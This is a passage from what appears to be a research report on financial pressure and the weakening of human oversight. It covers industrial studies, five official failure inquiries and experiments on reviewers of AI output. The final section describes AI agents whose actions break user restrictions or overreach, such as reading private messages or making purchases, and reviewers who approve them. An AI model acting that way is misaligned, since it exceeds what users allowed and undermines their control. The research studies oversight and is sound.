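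Other airline studies mostly found an effect in the same direction as Rose did. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Georges Dionne and colleagues that found some link between debt and accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. This is close to what we would expect under limited liability, because the owners of such an airline have little left to lose. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite Phillips and Sertsios, who found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Passengers notice these problems immediately, so distressed airlines let quality fall even where customers could see it.

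Economic pressures that affect all airlines also seem to affect safety. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found more accidents and incidents across the US industry when fuel prices, interest rates or stock market volatility rose. Stamolampros then tested whether managers' decisions or employees' stress was responsible, using safety violations as a sign of the first and employees' online reviews as a sign of the second. The evidence favoured managers' decisions. But a violation can also result from a tired mechanic's mistake, so violations are a poor measure of managers' decisions.

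Product recalls are the usual measure of failures in manufactured goods. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher likelihood of distress, had more recalls and more severe ones. Companies with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls, and Cohn and Wardlaw found a similar pattern for injuries. A company may have more recalls because it looks harder for defects, but that is unlikely to explain these results, since recalls are expensive and a company short of money would probably delay one if it could.

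### Companies that only just meet the forecast

A company with little debt and plenty of cash can still miss analysts' earnings forecasts. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell by 22%. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied whether efforts to avoid such a miss make workers less safe. They compared companies that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more.

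A study of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at those that only just met earnings forecasts, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. At the median workplace in that group, 4.24 of every 100 employees had a recorded injury in a year, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. Caskey and Ozel, who conducted the study, put the difference at roughly 12% in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*.

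They found signs of two causes. Among companies that only just met the forecast, injuries were higher where each employee produced more and where the company had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Output matters because safety precautions take time. The equivalent for AI oversight would be more work for each reviewer, which a company can impose without dismissing anyone. The evidence on spending is less direct because the accounts combine safety with many other overheads. It gets some support from a 2005 survey, cited by Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023) in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, in which a large proportion of managers admitted cutting maintenance and training to meet profit targets.

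Caskey and Ozel's method sorts companies by whether they reached the forecast, which probably makes the measured difference too small. Suppose two companies both rush their workers to gain three cents a share, and one ends up a cent above the forecast and the other a cent below. The method counts the first as under pressure and puts the second in the comparison group. Companies that met the forecast by luck have the same effect, because they are counted as under pressure even though they didn't rush their workers.

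There were fewer extra injuries where injuries were more expensive or harder to ignore. Among companies that only just met the forecast, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a strong union presence and 4.8% lower in states with high workers' compensation premiums. Companies that relied on government contracts also had fewer injuries, and governments often check bidders' safety records.

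Later researchers used the same approach to study other kinds of harm. Aneesh Raghunandan found that companies that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to break wage laws, for example by denying overtime pay. Jake Thomas and colleagues found that US companies released 15% more toxic substances when they were close to the forecast. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied a question more relevant to oversight, how easily managers could travel from headquarters to each workplace. According to UCLA Anderson Review, easier travel was normally associated with fewer violations, but with more when managers were under earnings pressure. A supervisor who visits to raise output may make a workplace less safe, so the number of supervisors could be a misleading measure of how much checking they do.

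### Why the riskiest airlines were close to their goal

Peter Madsen, a management researcher, found that US airlines were most likely to have an accident when their profits were close to their goal, which seems to contradict Rose's finding. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes his study of 133 airlines that had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. Madsen based each airline's profit goal on its recent results. For every 10% that profits differed from the goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

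Madsen found that airlines far below their financial targets were safer than those nearly on target, the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of money caused accidents. He thinks people take risks, often without realising it, when a goal is within reach. A manager who is certain to miss the target gains little by postponing maintenance to improve this year's result.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can fall short of a goal without being in financial distress. An airline whose margin drops from 15% to 8% is far below its recent results but can still pay for its mechanics, while one that has made almost nothing for years may be exactly on target. Analysts' forecasts already take a company's known troubles into account, so a nearly bankrupt company can meet a very low forecast and a rich one can miss a high forecast badly.

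Madsen's and Rose's findings are consistent for a long slump in profits but conflict for a sudden collapse. Suppose an airline's margin falls from 8% to 2% and stays there. In the first year, the margin is far below the airline's recent results, and Madsen's pattern implies a lower risk of accidents. After several years, 2% has become normal, so the airline is close to its goal and the same pattern implies a high risk. Rose's comparison with each airline's long-run average implies a higher risk throughout. Rose also estimated a steady trend, which cannot detect a peak in the middle, and studied different airlines in an earlier period.

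Debt and earnings pressure could therefore both raise injuries, at different companies or at the same one. When a private-equity firm buys out a listed company, the company no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts but usually takes on more debt. UCLA Anderson Review reports a 2020 finding that worker safety improved in the two years after such buyouts. The relief from earnings pressure may have helped safety more than the debt hurt it. But the new owners also plan to sell the company, and a clean safety record makes it easier to sell, so they have a reason to prevent injuries that other indebted companies may lack.

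### Results that point the other way

Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. This fits Jensen's argument that debt makes managers more disciplined, and it would also fit if fragile firms take more care to avoid losses large enough to ruin them. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that Filer and Golbe did not compare each firm or workplace with itself over time. They add that cuts to safety spending can hurt people without breaking a rule. These are good reasons to give the 2003 result less weight, but they do not rule out that debt sometimes makes a firm more careful.

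The most informative null result comes from *Corporations and COVID-19 in the Workplace* (Cohn, Guo and Wang, 2022), which used government records of workplace illness in 2020. Employers had to record work-related COVID-19 infections as respiratory conditions, and the yearly number of these conditions rose from under 6,000 to over 200,000. Infection rates varied more than three times as much within industries as between them, so there was plenty of variation that finances could have explained. However, companies with tighter financing constraints did not have higher infection rates.

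A workplace's injury record before the pandemic did predict infections. Workplaces with an injury rate one standard deviation higher in 2016 to 2019 had 10.5% more infections in 2020, and the link held when Cohn and colleagues compared workplaces within the same company. They suggest that spending on protection may take too long to work in a sudden crisis, or that companies cut other spending to pay for it. Safe habits seem to take years to build. A shortage of money could still have weakened those habits before the pandemic, which would have shown up as a higher injury rate. A company trying to improve its AI oversight after something goes wrong may have a similar problem, since it can hire reviewers faster than it can train them.

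By contrast, a 2021 study by Taylor Begley and Daniel Weagley, cited by Cohn and colleagues, found that US nursing homes with less readily available money were more likely to have infected residents. Nursing homes are more like an insurer using AI on its customers' claims than factories are, because they depend heavily on staff time and the people harmed were customers rather than employees.

Attention from the stock market may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers of these companies are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's finding, because analysts both set targets that managers want to reach and ask questions about how the company is run.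 However, analysts can only ask about problems they can see, and injury rates are much easier for them to find than the number of AI decisions each reviewer handles.

### When lenders gain control

When a company breaches its loan terms, its lenders gain influence over how it is run. About 40% of companies with debt breach a financial condition of their loans at some point, usually without going bankrupt. Chatterjee and colleagues studied what happens to workers afterwards, using 2,049 US companies whose loans required a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. They assumed that companies just below the minimum are otherwise much like those just above it.

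Companies in breach of their loan agreements had about 22% more health and safety violations over the next four quarters. The increase appeared at companies with high leverage or no credit rating, which find it hardest to borrow elsewhere. Chatterjee and colleagues found no significant increase at the most unionised companies.

They also report an 83% rise in penalties, but that figure deserves less weight. It comes from the logarithm of one plus the penalty. The average company had only 0.31 violations in four quarters, so at least 69% of the observations had no penalty. With so many zeros, the percentage depends heavily on the unit used for penalties.

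The findings on violations also call for caution, for two reasons. First, the companies on either side of the limit may not have been very similar. Among those within 20% of it, companies in breach averaged 0.38 violations and the others 0.16. Most of that gap disappeared once Chatterjee and colleagues adjusted for differences such as company size, but adjusting should change little if the two groups are nearly identical. Second, the violations are enforcement actions, not injuries. Some follow complaints from workers, who may complain more after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. Chatterjee and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on injury rates over a shorter period, which makes it less likely that complaints explain the whole result.

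Lenders can weaken safety without targeting it, by requiring a lower total budget and leaving managers to decide what to cut. Chatterjee and colleagues cite research by Falato and Liang, who found that companies cut their workforce by about 10% in the year after breaching a loan covenant, leaving the remaining employees with more work. An AI review team could shrink in the same way, even if the lender did not know it existed.

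The result suggests that lenders offer little protection against frequent, smaller harms to people outside the loan contract, and many AI errors cause harms of this kind. It is still consistent with the argument that lenders have a reason to pay for oversight, because that argument concerns errors large enough to stop a company repaying its loans, and a single injury rarely costs that much.

### Data breaches

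Cybersecurity resembles AI oversight more than factory safety does, because companies pay specialists to test and watch their software and the victims of failures are often customers. *Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations* (Doś, Flori and colleagues, 2026) compared the finances of companies in the United States, Europe and China with ratings from Bitsight, a firm that monitors companies' internet activity from outside. Companies with more debt were less likely to have the top rating. Larger companies and more profitable ones were also less likely to have it, which a lack of money alone would not explain.

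Doś and colleagues measured profit as return on equity, which divides profit by the owners' stake, and this may explain part of the oddity. A company that replaces some of its owners' money with loans shrinks that stake, so it can look more profitable simply because it has borrowed. Large companies also have more systems that can go wrong. The 1,211 observations all come from 2022, so Doś and colleagues could not compare each company with itself over time, which is the comparison that made the link between cash and workplace injuries disappear.

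Research at Singapore Management University links security breaches to earnings pressure. In data on US companies from 2005 to 2017, breaches were more likely at companies that had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, mainly those that appeared to be cutting to meet a short-term profit target. Companies tended to raise this spending after a breach at another firm in their industry, which suggests that managers had given security little thought before then.

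Both studies are harder to interpret because breaches may themselves damage finances. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) found that companies' debts rose and their financial health worsened after attackers stole customers' financial information. They also found that attacks were more common at well-known companies and at those whose boards paid less attention to risk. A careless board might both overspend and neglect security, leaving the company with weak finances and more breaches without either causing the other.

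### How far the results apply to AI oversight

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety that companies with cash-flow problems often pay their lenders at the expense of "softer claims that are more difficult to value". Spending on people who review AI output can fall into this category, at least when they protect customers or patients rather than the company's own money.

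Unlike many AI errors, injuries also cost employers money through higher wages, higher insurance premiums and lost working time. Unions can object on behalf of workers who know they have been hurt. Debt and earnings pressure had weaker effects on injuries where these deterrents were strong. A patient whose claim an AI system wrongly rejects may never learn why and has no union to complain to, so financial pressure could affect AI oversight more than it affects injuries.

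These percentages can't be used to estimate how much financially distressed firms would cut human oversight of AI. Injuries depend on machinery, weather and luck as well as supervision, so a 5.6% rise in injuries could result from a much larger cut in checking, or could occur without any cut.

The greatest difference between workplace injuries and AI errors is in how they are recorded. US employers covered by the rules must log every work-related injury that needs more than first aid, and large workplaces must send yearly totals to the government. Employers under-report some injuries, but an injured worker usually knows about the injury whether or not a supervisor was watching. There is mostly no such log for AI errors, and the reviewer is often the only person in a position to notice one. If a company halves its review team, it may record fewer errors even though its AI is making just as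 many. Repeating Cohn and Wardlaw's study with companies' own counts of AI errors could therefore show that indebted firms have the fewest, only because they check less of the AI's work.

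## What official investigations found after automation failures

After a serious failure, officials can demand internal documents and testimony that researchers comparing company accounts never see. These can show who removed or rejected a human check, and why. Such records exist for five failures of the 2010s: Knight Capital's trading software, Uber's test car in Arizona, the Boeing 737 MAX, and two government systems that accused people of wrongly claiming benefits. Only Uber's car used what most people would now call AI. The other systems followed fixed rules, but the people around them had the same job of catching a machine's errors in time. All five failures predate the AI-related staff cuts of 2025 and 2026.

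### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order, traces the failure back nine years. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

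In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1, reusing the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the work. Knight had no written rule requiring a second check for its order-routing system, though other groups in the company had written procedures for releasing code.

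From 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to fail in the same way.

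In 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July.

The order contains no evidence that Knight had rejected a second check to save money, or that it was short of money beforehand. A check costing $1,000 per release would have been worth paying for even if it prevented a loss of this size only once in 460,000 releases. Knight's owners bore most of the loss, so they had good reason to want the check. Probably nobody had thought of it. When Knight reviewed its controls, it never considered that the order-routing system might malfunction. After an earlier mistake, in October 2011, that cost nearly $7.5 million,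 Knight fixed only the specific fault behind it. The deadline may have contributed, since regulators approved the exchange's programme just four weeks before it started, but the SEC did not make that connection.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several safeguards that Uber had given up before the crash.

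The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this system off during tests because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's engineers also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. If maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake that hard merely to reduce the impact. Uber relied on a human operator to step in.

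Uber's test cars originally had two operators each. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one operator. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

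Uber could see the move from two operators to one as removing duplicated work, because it had not employed the second operator mainly as a safety check. The NTSB concluded that the change also removed a layer of protection. A second person might notice a hazard and would remind the first to pay attention. The remaining operator also had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

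Uber could have caught inattentive operators through the cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash.

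The operator streamed a video on her phone throughout the trip. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time, but this operator looked up about a second before the impact.

When a company removes safeguards one at a time, each loss can seem small. Suppose a car's emergency braking, its driver and a second operator each miss one hazard in ten, and their failures are unrelated. All three will miss the same hazard only once in 1,000. Without the braking and the second operator, the driver alone will miss one in ten, so 100 times as many hazards go unnoticed. Real safeguards are less independent, because two people can get bored at the same time, but a company that judges each cut separately will still underestimate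 the combined effect.

The NTSB did not examine Uber's finances. Uber was losing money, but its investors were still covering the losses, and its self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees and wanted more cars on the road. The cut from two operators per car to one looks like a way to expand faster, and there is no sign that Uber was struggling to pay its bills. Uber could also afford a second operator. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also tested much less, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour.

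### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, found that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo and tried hard to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

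Boeing employees authorized to check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, could have caught the danger. So could the FAA's own specialists and the pilots, who could take over in flight. According to the committee, the main problem was that these people lacked information or could not get their concerns acted on.

In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. In 2016, another employee with that authority raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the employee did not report them to the FAA. Both problems were central to the crashes more than two years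 later.

A Boeing simulator test also undermined the company's reliance on pilots. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the result, and was not required to. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

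The software took its reading from only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An alert was supposed to warn pilots if the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the planes, and Boeing kept delivering them even though it knew this.

In October 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX more than 20 times before the plane crashed near Jakarta. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died in the recovery effort. The FAA grounded the MAX, which was still out of service 18 months later. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that Boeing lost billions of dollars.

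Boeing was profitable when it developed the plane. In November 2011, it won its largest single order up to then, worth $22 billion, from Lion Air. The pressure came from a competitor, and there is no sign that Boeing had trouble paying its debts. But the committee's report represents the views of one party's staff and is not a neutral account of everyone's motives. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. Other problems also contributed. For example, the day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the refurbished sensor that gave the false readings.

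### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under heavier financial strain before its failure than any of the three companies appears to have been. Michigan Public (2011) reported that unemployment in the state rose above 14% during the recession that began in 2007, and that Michigan borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay claims. The state's Auditor General estimated that the agency's failure to catch overpayments and fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million.

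In 2011, the agency and private contractors began developing a new system, MiDAS, to automate decisions in as much of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of a later court case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A state report described the $47 million system as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

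MiDAS went into use in October 2013. It searched claimants' records for discrepancies and sent them multiple-choice questionnaires. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the system automatically recorded a finding of fraud. It then began collecting the money, sometimes by intercepting tax refunds or taking part of people's wages.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the agency until 2011 and later led its policy group, testified that he advised against the rules MiDAS used to find fraud. He wanted each finding to rest on substantial evidence, and said his advice "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded this testimony in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* but could not establish which director he had told. Geskey was a defendant in the case, so he had a reason to present himself as a critic of the rules.

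Around August 2015, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a US Labor Department official told her that federal rules did not let an automated system make these decisions. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department formally found a violation that November.

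Reviews of the old cases found high error rates, though the figures cover different groups. The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the findings were wrong in cases the computer had decided. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database puts the total at about 44,000 wrong findings out of 62,784, or 70%. If that total includes the computer-decided cases, the error rate in the rest was below 70% but still high. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 cases, in which the agency had reversed 47.5% of those examined that year. If staff had taken part in the original decisions, their involvement was a weak safeguard.

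Claimants such as Grant Bauserman were the first to lose money. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. It took his tax refund in June 2015, then cancelled the finding that September and returned his money. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, held that people in his position could sue the state for damages, which would come from public funds. In the separate federal case, Geskey and Moffett-Massey did not have to pay damages because the appeal judgment, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), held that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

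The state's debt may have encouraged the agency to automate, but the main evidence for this is the timing. The Auditor General's criticism would have pushed the agency in the same direction even without money problems. The safeguard that disappeared had protected claimants rather than the state's money. Missed fraud cost the state money, while a false accusation brought money in, at least until the claimant won an appeal.

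### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, left people on benefits to disprove debts a computer had calculated. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, examined how the scheme came about and reported in 2023. Before Robodebt, government staff investigated when a person's reported income did not match tax records. The scheme largely replaced this work with a request that the person explain the difference. If they could not, the system could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

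This method gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns her A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden earnings during the months when she had none. A staff member who looked at her payslips would see the mistake at once.

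Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with social security law. Officials nevertheless put forward a proposal that did not disclose the need to change the law, and ministers approved the scheme as a savings measure in the 2015 budget. The government wanted to reduce its deficit but could borrow without difficulty. Hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful debts, and the inquiry heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in late 2019 and later refunded the money and paid compensation.

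### Cost and schedule pressure without distress

| Case | Human check | Why it was missing or failed | Finances beforehand | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Second technician to check new code | No rule required it, and no cost motive appears | No sign of distress | Mostly Knight's owners, who lost over $460 million |
| Uber | Second operator in each test car | One operator per car allowed more cars | Losing money, but funded by investors | The pedestrian who died |
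| Boeing | Company engineers, FAA specialists and pilots | Pressure on cost and schedule, and withheld information | Profitable | 346 people on board, a diver, and Boeing's owners |
| Michigan | Staff review before a fraud finding | The agency wanted to automate as much as possible | State had borrowed almost $4 billion | Claimants, then taxpayers |
| Robodebt | Staff investigation before a debt notice | Budget savings | Deficit, but able to borrow | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers |

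No company in the table appears to have been close to default when it went without the check. Boeing is the clearest example of cost and schedule pressure. Uber's decision to use one operator per car also fits reasonably well, because it made each test cheaper and allowed more of them. At Knight, the only hint of such pressure is the launch date. The cases therefore show that oversight can fail badly at organisations that could afford it, which is also true of the large health insurers.

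The Michigan case comes closest to financial distress, but the arguments about limited liability and risk-shifting do not apply to a state agency because it has no shareholders. A cash shortage or a missed target could affect an agency much as it would a company, and the Michigan evidence is consistent with both.

Knight's severe financial trouble came after the failure. Someone who looked only at its accounts from late 2012 would see a financially weak company with poor controls and might conclude that the weakness had caused them.

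Counting reviewers would have revealed Uber's cut but missed much of what went wrong elsewhere. People at Boeing and in the Australian government raised the problem before the harm occurred, and Geskey says he did the same in Michigan, but their warnings did not change the decisions. Warnings can be ignored for ordinary reasons, such as a deadline or a promised saving. The theory that threatened organisations become rigid predicts similar behaviour, but neither Boeing nor the Australian government was facing a threat to its survival.

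### What five failures cannot show

No company on this list was clearly distressed, but that is only weak evidence that distress does not matter. Suppose 1,000 companies use automated systems and 100 of them are in distress. If 40% of the distressed companies cut an important check, compared with 10% of the others, then 40 distressed companies and 90 sound ones lack it. If disasters happen only at companies without the check, and are equally likely at each of them, 69% will happen at sound companies because there are more of them. Three disasters picked at random would all come from sound companies about a third of the time, even though distress made companies four times as likely to cut the check.

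Official investigations probably skew the sample further towards financially sound companies. A failure at a planemaker or a large broker affects many people and prompts an inquiry, while a small, indebted company may close before anyone examines how it used its software.

Investigators also had no particular reason to look for financial motives. The SEC was enforcing a rule on brokers' access to markets, and the NTSB was trying to prevent another crash. If someone at Knight had proposed a second check and been told it was too expensive, a settlement order might not mention it. Uber's explanation for using one operator comes from the company itself. The records are therefore much better evidence of which check was missing than of why it was missing.

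Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The order on Knight does not include how many harmless error messages its staff received on an ordinary morning, so it is unclear how unusual the 97 emails would have seemed before 9:30. Judging Boeing's engineers fairly would likewise require knowing how many internal concerns they had investigated and correctly set aside. Cutting costs also looks more reckless when a disaster follows. Uber ran cars with a single operator for about five months before the crash, and for most of that time the decision would have looked like a success.

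The bigger gap is that nobody has counted the distressed firms that kept their checks, or the disasters those checks prevented. Successful oversight seldom leaves much of a record. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, for example, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same Lion Air plane. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the system. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the flight.

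## Experiments on how much human reviewers catch

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors and recording who notices them. In a hypothetical example, a company's AI system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 20 wrong. Four reviewers have about two minutes for each case and catch 12 of the errors. The company then dismisses two reviewers, and the remaining two have about one minute for each case and catch 7. The number of errors missed each day rises from 8 to 13, an increase of more than 60%, although a person still formally reviews every case.

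The company now records 7 caught errors a day instead of 12. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, the company saves $600 a day and lets through five more errors. The cut therefore saves the company money if each error costs it less than $120, even if the same error costs a customer thousands.

Recent experiments suggest that catching 12 of 20 errors is realistic, and perhaps optimistic when errors are this rare. The evidence on the effect of halving the time per case is much weaker.

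### Checking AI-written code and AI agents' actions

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic tests did not reveal. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed just 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

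A manager would have learned little by asking these reviewers how confident they were, and slightly more by asking how thoroughly they had checked, because they rated their thoroughness higher on the tasks where they caught the fault. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

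Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some working developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

Agents that send emails or spend money often ask a person for permission first. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 such requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file it built from raw invoice data that the user said not to share. Each of four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different amount of information.

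| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

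The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Better review took about twice as long as the quickest kind, or roughly nine hours instead of four and a half for 1,000 requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Some of their approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

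Outside the lab, many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking permission. Otherwise, these users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

### When the AI suggests a wrong answer

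Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured it among 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

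Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as normal, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings, but there were only 30 readings in each group. A company that keeps its cheapest reviewers and dismisses its most experienced ones may therefore lose a larger share of its oversight than of its reviewers.

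Reviewers can also recognise a problem and still follow the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw incorrect AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's care to fit the AI's estimate.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. Since the AI is usually right, the readers could be more accurate overall with its feedback and still be a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

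### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when there are fewer to find. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications and found a large effect. People became more reluctant to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from other items. The effect was about as large in professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners as in novices, and time limits made no reliable difference. The smaller studies tended to report the largest effects, so the average is probably somewhat too high.

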